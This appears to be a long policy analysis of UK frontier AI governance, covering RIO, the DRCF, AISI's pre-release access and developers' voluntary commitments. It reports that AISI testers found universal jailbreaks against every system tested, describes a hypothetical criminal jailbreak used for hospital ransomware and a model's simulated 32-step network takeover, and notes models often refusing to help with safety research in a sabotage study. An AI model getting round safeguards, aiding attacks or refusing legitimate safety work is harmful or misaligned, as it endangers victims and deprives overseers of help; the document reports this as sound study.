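RIO and the Civil Aviation Authority helped a company fly blood samples across London by drone in two minutes, a trip that takes a van more than half an hour. But Willetts admitted he was frustrated that the service had not spread further. Each new health authority wanted its own clearance for essentially the same service, and RIO could not tell it to accept the first authority's decision.

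It is hard to judge the office as a whole because it publishes no performance measures of its own, only those the government uses for regulation in general. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the committee and had helped develop the idea of RIO while her party was in opposition, repeatedly asked for measures specific to the office. The numbers of businesses and regulators it has dealt with measure only how busy it has been.

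In January 2026 ministers added robotics and defence to RIO's priorities and opened a portal for businesses to report obstructive rules, according to DSIT's *Red tape to be slashed for British robotics and defence innovators*. Frontier AI was still not a priority. In July Willetts suggested that RIO could in future look at a related subject, when the law should let an autonomous system act and when it should require a human decision. He thought current legislation required human decisions "rather randomly", but said ministers would choose what RIO worked on.

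### RIO after the 2026 reorganisation

Eight days after that hearing, Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and moved its science and innovation work to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), as Penketh describes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The UK government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention RIO, but it most likely moved to BIST, because the old business department already led on regulation policy. If so, RIO is no longer in the same department as AISI, which is now in the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works in both departments, though.

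Lord Teverson, a Liberal Democrat peer, had asked Willetts in February whether RIO needed to be closer to the Cabinet Office to have any effect. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, put a different body at the centre of government by restoring the Better Regulation Executive, first set up in 2005, as a joint operation of the Treasury and the Prime Minister's office. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that its task is to help cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year. That target is unrelated to the capabilities of frontier models. The government now had two offices for making regulation faster or cheaper, but still no regulator for frontier developers.

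### Earlier attempts at coordination

The 2023 White Paper gave coordination to a "central function", a team inside DSIT that would assess risks that crossed sectors, look ahead for new ones, check whether regulators were applying the five principles consistently, and help innovators navigate the rules. In February 2024 ministers said they were building the team and would set up a steering committee of officials and regulators that spring. The central function had no more power than RIO, but it had a wider brief because it was supposed to look for dangers that no regulator covered, whereas RIO mainly looks for rules that get in the way of a product.

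The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is older than both. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), formed it in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined as a full member the next year. The four publish joint research and try to keep their rules from conflicting. In 2024 they began a pilot service that gave companies a single answer to questions involving more than one regulator. In September 2025 RIO gave the forum £800,000 to develop a prototype library of digital rules. Willetts called the DRCF "a great initiative", and the government has since set up similar groups of regulators for quantum technology and engineering biology.

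Membership is voluntary, and the forum has no powers beyond those its members already hold. In March 2026 it published a paper warning that AI agents trading in a market might learn to collude without anyone noticing. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* treats this as an early warning of the AI-led cyber-attacks that summer. That gives the paper too much credit, since it was about markets and the attacks came out of security tests. None of the four regulators could have stopped a developer from running a dangerous test, even if the paper had predicted the attacks exactly.

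### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal group pays for access to a frontier model and gets around its refusals. The model finds an unknown flaw in an English hospital trust's patient-record software and writes code to exploit it. The group locks the records and demands a ransom, and the hospital cancels operations for two weeks. The trust, the software supplier and the model's developer all had some chance to prevent this. The table shows roughly what each public body could require of them under existing law.

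| Body | Hospital trust | Software supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department, under network security regulations of 2018 | Adequate security and a report of the incident within 72 hours; it can inspect the trust and fine it up to £17 million | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| ICO | Secure handling of patients' data and a report of the breach within 72 hours | Secure handling of any patient data it processes for the trust | Lawful handling of personal data, but no limits on what the model can do |
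| Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals | Safe care, including plans for when systems fail | Nothing | Nothing |
| MHRA, which regulates medical devices | Very little | Reports, repairs or withdrawal, if the software counts as a medical device | Nothing, if the model has no medical purpose |
| Ofcom | Nothing | Nothing | Possible duties about illegal content on its chatbot, which fit hacking badly |
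| CMA | Nothing | Very little | Honest claims to consumers |
| AISI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; it can only ask to test the model |

The FCA has no role because no financial firm is involved. The police could pursue the attackers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and seek their account records. They would struggle to prosecute the developer, because supplying a hacking tool is an offence only if the supplier intends the misuse or believes it likely.

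The hospital has the most duties, though it knows the least about the model. The supplier has fewer, but can face large fines for breaching them. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, a software company that handled data for the NHS, £3.07 million over security failings that preceded a ransomware attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security duties to more IT companies and let regulators designate critical suppliers.

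Regulators have almost no power over the developer. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the ICO says it has "regular proactive supervisory engagement" with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also demand information about personal data, so if the attackers had pasted stolen records into the chatbot, the ICO could ask what the developer had done with them. But it could not order the developer to stop the model from writing attack code. No regulator could have required the developer to test the model before release or to report afterwards that it had helped to close a hospital.

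Ministers began to consider incident reporting in October 2026. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that it might apply only to the "victims", meaning operators of essential services, and leave out AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A hospital, for example, would report that its records were locked, but it might never learn that an AI model was involved.

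Better coordination would help with part of this. The health department, the ICO and the Care Quality Commission could agree on one set of questions for the hospital, so that its staff did not have to fill in three forms during an emergency. The ICO is the only one of the three in the DRCF. Allison Gardner, who used to work on AI regulation in the health service, told Willetts that checks on AI systems after hospitals had bought them were "very ad hoc". He accepted that RIO had gaps here too, and said it had worked much more with the MHRA than with the Care Quality Commission. Better coordination would not give these bodies a power over the developer, which none of them has.

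Such a power might not have saved the hospital, because the attackers could have switched to an open-weight model. A supplier that found and fixed the flaw first would have stopped them whichever model they used. The argument for regulating the developer is that one strong safeguard on a widely used model could protect thousands of hospitals and businesses, some of which will always be slow to fix their software.

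### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

The most developed proposal for a general AI regulator from within Parliament is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in November 2023. It would have required ministers to create an AI Authority, whose main functions were to:

- make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and did so consistently;
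- look for gaps in their responsibilities and coordinate a review of laws such as those on product safety and privacy;
- monitor risks across the economy;
- support sandboxes;
- accredit independent auditors of AI.

Much of this closely follows the White Paper's list of tasks for its central function. Lord Holmes wanted to move those tasks from a team of officials, which ministers could shrink or forget about, to a body that Parliament required ministers to create. He also wrote the five principles into the bill, but placed the duty to have regard to them on the Authority.

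The bill would have placed far more duties on companies than the White Paper proposed. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to appoint an AI officer, responsible for safe and unbiased use, and let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have had to give customers clear warnings and labels. Ministers would have set out most of the details in secondary legislation, which could have created offences and fines.

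The bill had no coverage threshold and defined AI broadly enough to include a hairdresser's booking assistant, so on its face the hairdresser would have needed an AI officer. Ministers could have written exemptions, but Parliament would have voted on the duty before seeing them. The bill also did surprisingly little about the most capable models. In the hospital example, auditors could have examined the developer's systems, and the Authority would probably have noticed that no regulator covered its model. But the bill did not require a safety test before a model's release or give the Authority an express power to block the release.

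The Lords debated the bill at second reading in March 2024 and passed it on 10 May, so it got further than most private members' bills. It had reached the Commons but lapsed when the general election ended the session. Lord Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but it had not had a second reading by the end of that year. Private members' bills cannot be carried over, so this version also lapsed when the session ended in 2026.

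Conservative ministers opposed the bill because they thought it was too early to legislate. They preferred to rely on regulators who knew their own sectors, and said the government's central function was already doing much of what the Authority would do. Labour ministers also wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI, and planned a narrower law for the most powerful models. Mondaq reports that the government was still rejecting the single-regulator model in 2026, when Lord Holmes cited his bill in support of Lord Birt's amendment for a single cyber regulator.

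The objection to the bill's breadth is a good one, because a general authority would have spent much of its time on businesses that existing regulators already supervise. The Conservatives' claim that their central function made the Authority unnecessary is weaker, because a team without powers could find the gap in the regulation of developers but could not close it. Labour accepted that there was a gap, but its own bill never appeared.

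### The choice of institution

Willetts makes the best case for keeping a coordinator without powers. He told MPs that an extra regulator over all the others would be "very high risk", since it could concentrate their powers in one body and leave the system extremely complicated. He finds that regulators usually act if ministers back him and he brings them evidence. Gardner replied that the ICO already regulates across every sector and seems to do so reasonably well. That is true, but the ICO enforces one body of law, which is much easier than supervising every use of AI.

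A coordinator also costs little, and ministers can set one up without an Act. Its weakness is that regulators can ignore it. Since 2015 a law has let ministers require regulators to have regard to economic growth, but Willetts told the Industry and Regulators Committee that by and large it had not had the hoped-for impact. That suggests a similar duty to consider AI principles might also have little effect. When Onwurah asked him about new areas that might have no regulator, he said RIO would identify the gap, though that leaves someone else to fill it.

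An Act putting AISI on a statutory footing would deal with a different problem. It could set the institute's purpose, stop a minister from abolishing it and require it to publish its findings. But developers would notice little difference unless the Act also gave AISI a right to test their models, which was the part of Kyle's plan that mattered most to them. The extra security also has drawbacks. Parliament might set objectives that suit today's models and are slow to change, and an institute further from ministers might find it harder to work with the intelligence agencies. Lord Tarassenko has proposed statutory powers for AISI as amendments to the cyber security bill.

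Turning AISI into a regulator would make the best use of its staff. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a separate regulator would have to compete for them with both AISI and companies that pay far more. AISI could also act faster if it had a regulator's powers. For example, if its testers got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, AISI could order the developer to fix the problem instead of asking. But an enforcement body needs lawyers, formal procedures and evidence that will hold up on appeal. Some researchers who joined AISI to study new models might leave if their work shifted to enforcement.

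A new regulator could cover all AI, as Lord Holmes proposed and the Joint Committee on Human Rights urged in September 2026. This would give the public one place to complain, but the regulator's work would overlap with that of the MHRA, the ICO and many others. Alternatively, a new regulator could supervise only frontier developers and leave the hospital and its supplier to their existing regulators. This option fits the gap in the hospital example much better.

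A frontier regulator would still take time to build. Ofcom had years to prepare for the Online Safety Act and already employed hundreds of people, yet the first main duties under the Act took effect about 17 months after it became law. Frontier AI may change a great deal in that time. A body that oversaw perhaps ten companies would also depend on them for much of its information and might hire from them, so it could come to see the risks as they do. Ministers could save time by giving the job to Ofcom, but Ofcom would have to learn how to test models or rely on AISI.

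If ministers only want to make existing regulators quicker and more consistent, RIO and the DRCF are sensible tools and need little more power. Binding rules for developers need an enforcer, and a small regulator for frontier models is easier to justify than an authority for all AI.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

A common argument for keeping AISI separate from any regulator is that AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. Developers let it test unreleased models, and its staff learn most when engineers are frank about what worries them. If AISI could fine a company for what it found, the company's lawyers would advise the engineers to say less. The company might hand over a model later, with its safeguards on, or not at all. AISI would then lose much of the information it needed for enforcement.

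This is currently a strong argument because Britain has a lot to lose. Narayan says Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Most of those companies are American and could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

If the law required companies to give AISI access, it would no longer need their permission to test models. A company that wanted to keep selling in Britain could not then punish AISI for enforcing the rules by shutting it out. Other regulators both inspect and enforce. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, inspects nuclear sites and can refuse permission to operate them. Operators talk to it because they cannot run a reactor without its consent.

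But a legal right of access gets testers only what the law describes. An Act can require a developer to supply a model with its safeguards off, though it is much harder to require an engineer to mention a strange result that nobody has asked about. Aviation deals with this by separating investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel evidence, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority handles enforcement. Separation can therefore be useful even when the investigator has the power to compel evidence.

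Another, perhaps better, reason to separate AISI from the regulator is that AISI both tests developers' safeguards and helps improve them. If it were also the regulator, it might have to decide whether to punish a company for the failure of a safeguard it had helped design. It might also be reluctant to admit that one of its own tests had missed something.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee backed a regulator separate from AISI in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Separating the two raises the practical problem of what AISI should tell the regulator. If AISI shares everything, developers will treat talking to AISI as talking to the regulator, and the separation will achieve very little. But the regulator will have to repeat AISI's tests with fewer experts if AISI shares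 nothing. Parliament could require AISI to report any finding of severe danger and let it keep the rest confidential, but it would have to define "severe", and developers would want to know the definition before they spoke freely.

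## How far developers kept their voluntary commitments

By late 2024 frontier developers had promised to give the British government early access to their models and, at the Seoul summit, to publish safety frameworks and act on them. Anyone can compare a published framework with the promise. Early access is harder to check, because often only the developer and AISI know when testing began, how long it lasted and whether the model's safeguards were on.

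### AISI's access to unreleased models

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test a model before release. Google DeepMind had come closest, allowing some tests on its best Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Bletchley arrangement was loose enough that a company could withhold a model without clearly breaking its commitment.

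The institute published its first results that May. They covered five publicly available language models, which the institute identified only by colour, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed.

Access improved over the summer. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. At the end of the year, the British institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests on two more models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, carried out before their release. The reports named the models and described the tests, which covered biology, cyber-attack and software development. The testers warned that they had limited time and resources. The joint tests showed that a company could give two governments an unreleased model, let them publish their findings, and still launch it on schedule.

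During 2025, developers began to give government testers more than the model itself. In September, OpenAI said it had given AISI non-public details of its safeguards and versions of its systems with some of those safeguards switched off, and that AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses. Anthropic said British and American government testers had found a way round its protections that led it to restructure them rather than patch one fault. These are the companies' own accounts, but they have little reason to invent weaknesses in their products.

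The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of this work in December 2025. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's safety rules on almost any subject. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They could still bypass the protections of every system they tested, and the strength of those protections varied between companies. AISI's advice probably accounts for some of the improvement, but developers also have commercial reasons to strengthen their safeguards, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

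AISI has used its access to study models' behaviour as well as their abilities. In a case study published in 2026, its researchers tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if a developer used them as coding assistants. One was an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but the unreleased Opus model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

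In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out in September.

#### What outsiders can find out

Most public knowledge of this record comes from developers' system cards, which describe the tests on a new model, and from AISI's posts. Developers decide what to include in these cards, and a company that refused AISI access would be unlikely to disclose it. Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, so in January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested".

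Keeping tests secret makes sense before a launch, when confirming one would reveal a company's plans, but it is much harder to defend months afterwards. In May 2024 the Commons science committee had asked for the next government to name developers that refused access, and Narayan's answer ruled that out. Ministers do make general claims, such as saying in May 2026 that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment (Westminster Brief). But "engaged" could mean a single meeting or a month of testing with the safeguards off.

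Parliament has had trouble getting answers from AISI itself. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a September letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a July request to meet his committee unconfirmed for almost two months. It had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. This may have been just poor administration, but it matters because AISI is almost the only body that can tell MPs whether companies are cooperating.

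### What one evaluation found

Access allowed AISI, for example, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic announced the model that month but offered it only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit flaws in software, so most British businesses could not have tested it themselves.

AISI put Mythos Preview in a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

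Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. With three successes in ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The network had no defensive staff or tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed first attempt might warn the defenders. The result is therefore more relevant to small, poorly defended organisations than to banks.

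Even so, it gave ministers and companies an independent measurement of a capability they would otherwise have known about mainly from Anthropic. But if Anthropic had decided to sell the model to everyone, AISI could only have advised against it.

### Studies that scored the companies

The easiest Seoul promise to check was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories (up from an original sixteen) had published one, some of them late. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and released it in August.

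The 2025 evaluation that found these twelve frameworks vague scored each one against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or said clearly which capabilities would make it pause development.

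The study is better evidence that the Seoul commitments demanded too little than that companies broke them. A score of 35% does not mean that a company broke 65% of its promises, because the commitments did not require companies to meet the standards of the nuclear or aviation industries. A company can keep most of what it promised at Seoul by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly.

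Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring compliance. They turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

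Those zeros are hard to interpret because a company may have excellent security and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The researchers did not inspect any servers, so they could measure only whether companies had given the public reason to believe them. They recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence that they are keeping their promises.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses expert judgement instead. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of specialists graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute wants much stricter regulation, which is a reason for some caution about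 the grades, although readers can weight the public indicators differently.

All three studies depend heavily on documents the companies wrote. The companies that publish most tend to score best, and a careless company with a good policy team could probably outscore a careful one that publishes little. None of the studies could show whether engineers had followed the framework when a launch date was near.

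### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The signatories included Baroness Kidron, who had led the fight over copyright, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. They said the release set a dangerous precedent and asked Google to say clearly how it would keep its promises.

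Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had examined the model. It had earlier said that the March version was an "experimental" release, and that it normally published a model card when a model became generally available. But Google told TIME, which reported the letter, that it had given AISI the model only after the March release.

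Google has a case on the wording. The Seoul text requires companies to report publicly on their risk assessments and any outside involvement in them, but it sets no deadline and requires outside testing only as appropriate. The parliamentarians were right about the purpose, though. People were using the model from 25 March, and a report published a month later cannot help them decide whether to trust it. A company that can call a widely available product "experimental" can delay its report until most of the public's exposure has already happened.

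Google could decide for itself what its promise meant by a release, because nobody else had the authority to decide. Under a legal duty, a regulator or a court would have had to make that decision. Google faced some bad publicity but no penalty.

### How a company can change its own promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was among the industry's best-known voluntary safety policies and influenced the Seoul commitments. When Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe, regardless of what competitors were doing.

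A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it both had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It could continue development if a competitor were equally advanced.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace, while the company that had stopped would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence others. Anthropic also said that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped would bind its rivals, that it was harder than expected to tell from tests whether a model was dangerous, and that some of the strongest protections were probably beyond the reach of any single company. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish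 safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of those reports.

The argument about competitors is serious, and the new policy may be a more honest forecast of how Anthropic would behave. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the company. TIME quoted Chris Painter of METR, who feared that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually without any single moment that raised an alarm.

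The revision also appears to conflict with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a close race. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can count only the risk its model adds to what rivals have already released. Anthropic needed no one's permission to make the revision, and neither did OpenAI when it moved in a similar direction in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

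Developers told MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law notes that the same hearings showed companies using different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether they had met them. Self-assessment is a weak check on a company that can also change its thresholds.

Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to the Associated Press story on WSOC-TV. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company competing with other developers, but Anthropic chose its length and could end it early without breaking any rule.

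### The interruption of September 2026

Until September 2026, the disputes had been about what companies chose to do. That month it emerged that the American government could also decide what AISI tested.

There had been warnings since June, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after officials learned of a way around their safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published that month by the defence think tank RUSI, described how governments were coming to treat access to frontier models as a security matter, which leaves decisions to fewer people, with less public debate. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk that Britain would lose access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к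 новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's coverage.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations only, and AISI was not among them. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible.

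On 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the withheld model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to reduce them. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

Later in the month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard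 ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest model.

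#### What was blocked, and for how long

Official statements establish less than many headlines suggested. De Zoete confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear when it released the model that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models in the world, and the test of Astra supports his statement.

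The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that no minister confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access", which implies that Britain had never entirely lost it. Infosecurity Magazine, by contrast, wrote that testing had "resumed" after the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States, a claim that goes well beyond what either government has said publicly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but officials named only Mythos 5.1.

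The American request was also narrower than a ban. According to Politico, the White House wanted to test the models and secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, but AISI still tested Astra before release, possibly because the American government had finished with it in time.

The interruption's start and end dates are uncertain. Some British officials suspected from the start that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at Washington's request, but nobody has published the date of any such request. Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. That is a reasonable estimate of the interruption's length if AISI received the model at that point, but Narayan did not say that it had. The only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

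AISI may therefore have missed a single model for about six weeks. That model was important because Anthropic presented it as its most advanced for biology and cyber-security, two of the subjects AISI was set up to test. Six weeks is a long time when developers replace their best models every few months.

### What voluntary access has won

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI has been highly effective. It says AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, attracted technical experts into government for less than industry pays, and built testing tools that other organisations now use. It also warns that AISI's way of working depends on companies' goodwill.

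The case for leaving access voluntary is that cooperation led to better testing than a law would have. Developers showed AISI information they normally keep secret, and a legal duty drafted in 2023 might have covered only the finished product.

It is plausible that developers are less frank when governments compel them to cooperate, but the British record cannot prove it, because no government with a comparable institute has tried compulsion for long enough to compare. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a developer that refuses. It is too early to tell whether developers will become less frank with the Commission.

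The record shows that AISI's access can be good without being secure. Anthropic had been among AISI's closest partners, yet its model was the one that AISI missed. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that in September 2025 the British and American governments committed to "advancing the partnership" between their institutes and to exchanging staff. A year later, however, the American government wanted British testers to wait.

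It isn't clear that Anthropic broke a promise, because the phrase Sunak used in 2023, "early or priority access", does not specify which models are covered or what happens if another government objects. A voluntary commitment that can lapse without anyone breaking it is a poor basis for a national testing programme. Narayan came close to saying this on 12 October, when he warned that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

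### What a legal right of access could secure

In November 2026, the Commons business committee proposed a statutory right of access to models. This right would be strongest against companies that want to sell a model in Britain. Parliament could require them to give AISI the model a fixed time before release, with its safeguards off, and could set a fine based on worldwide revenue. The rule would also cover developers that have never worked closely with AISI. Ministers could publish the names of companies that refused, so outsiders would no longer have to guess from system cards which ones had.

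Such a law would have settled some of the earlier disputes. Google would have had to give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, provided the law counted an "experimental" launch as a release. Companies could not have spent the months after Bletchley working out whether testing was practical.

A duty that begins when a company supplies a model in Britain would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer that model to any British customer. Parliament could instead require any developer doing business in Britain to submit all its frontier models, wherever it sells them. Anthropic sells other models in Britain and would have put that business at risk by refusing.

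A wider duty of this kind would have helped in September. As far as is publicly known, the White House made a request, not a legal order, so a conflicting British law would have given a company a respectable reason to refuse. Without such a law, a company had little reason to put AISI's wishes ahead of those of its own government.

The US government could respond by turning the request into an order, though, and the export controls of June show that it can do so quickly. The company would then have to break either American or British law. An American company with most of its staff, computers and customers in the United States would almost certainly obey the American order, then either pay the British fine or leave the British market. British hospitals and businesses could then lose services they rely on, and AISI still would not have the model. Ministers might therefore hesitate to enforce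 the duty against a major supplier.

Britain has more power over what is physically in the country. A court could order a London office to produce documents or test results that it holds, and could penalise its directors for refusing. This power matters most for Google DeepMind, though its parent company is American and may keep the model's parameters on servers abroad.

Companies could also respond to a mandatory testing period by launching later in Britain than elsewhere, as some have done with AI products in the European Union. A delay of a few weeks would be a small drawback if the tests found something serious. But during that time British organisations would lack the newest defensive tools, while attackers abroad might already have them.

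Only an agreement with the United States could deal directly with American export controls. It could exempt AISI from them, or limit how long the American government may have sole access to a model before British testers receive it. To be worth much, it would have to be firmer than the September 2025 commitment, which did not stop the American government from asking companies a year later to hold models back.

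## Binding rules and support for innovation

Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, release their newest models here as early as in the United States, and sell them to British organisations that still make little use of AI. A national rule on developers could hinder any of these aims. A company might build its next data centre in a country with less demanding rules, or delay a launch while it waits for test results. But a rule might also help if hospitals and small manufacturers were more willing to buy AI once the underlying model had been independently checked.

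The effect of binding rules on investment depends largely on what triggers the duty. If Parliament regulates every company that supplies a frontier model in Britain, a developer could not avoid the duty by putting its data centre in France. A duty triggered by training a model in Britain, or by having a research office in London, would fall hardest on the companies that had invested most. Retaliation is also a serious risk because so few companies provide the money. Microsoft alone accounted for £22 billion of the £31 billion that American companies announced alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal, according to The Independent's *Starmer’s AI push at risk from public scepticism, think tank warns*.

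### The Action Plan and the AI Growth Lab

On 10 January 2025, ministers told MPs that specific AI legislation was necessary. Three days later, they accepted all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for them. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) promised faster planning decisions and electricity connections for data centres, and said that "blockers" had controlled the public discussion for too long. Most of the plan is about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in business and public services.

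A year later, the UK government said it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. It had designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with planning and power, and valued the resulting investment at £28.2 billion. It also said companies had pledged a total of £68 billion since the plan's launch. Progress on regulation was slower, and Lewis Silkin (2026) counted only half of the plan's recommendations in that area as met.

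When the government listed its achievements, it also included £240 million for AISI and called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". Ministers were therefore already funding AI safety as part of their growth policy, although they had not required anything of developers.

The AI Growth Lab is the part of the policy that most directly concerns regulation. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, proposed a sandbox covering the whole economy. Regulators would change particular rules for selected AI products, under supervision, and observe the results. The department's main examples were planning, clinical care and robotics, according to techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*. DSIT also asked how ministers could make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation.

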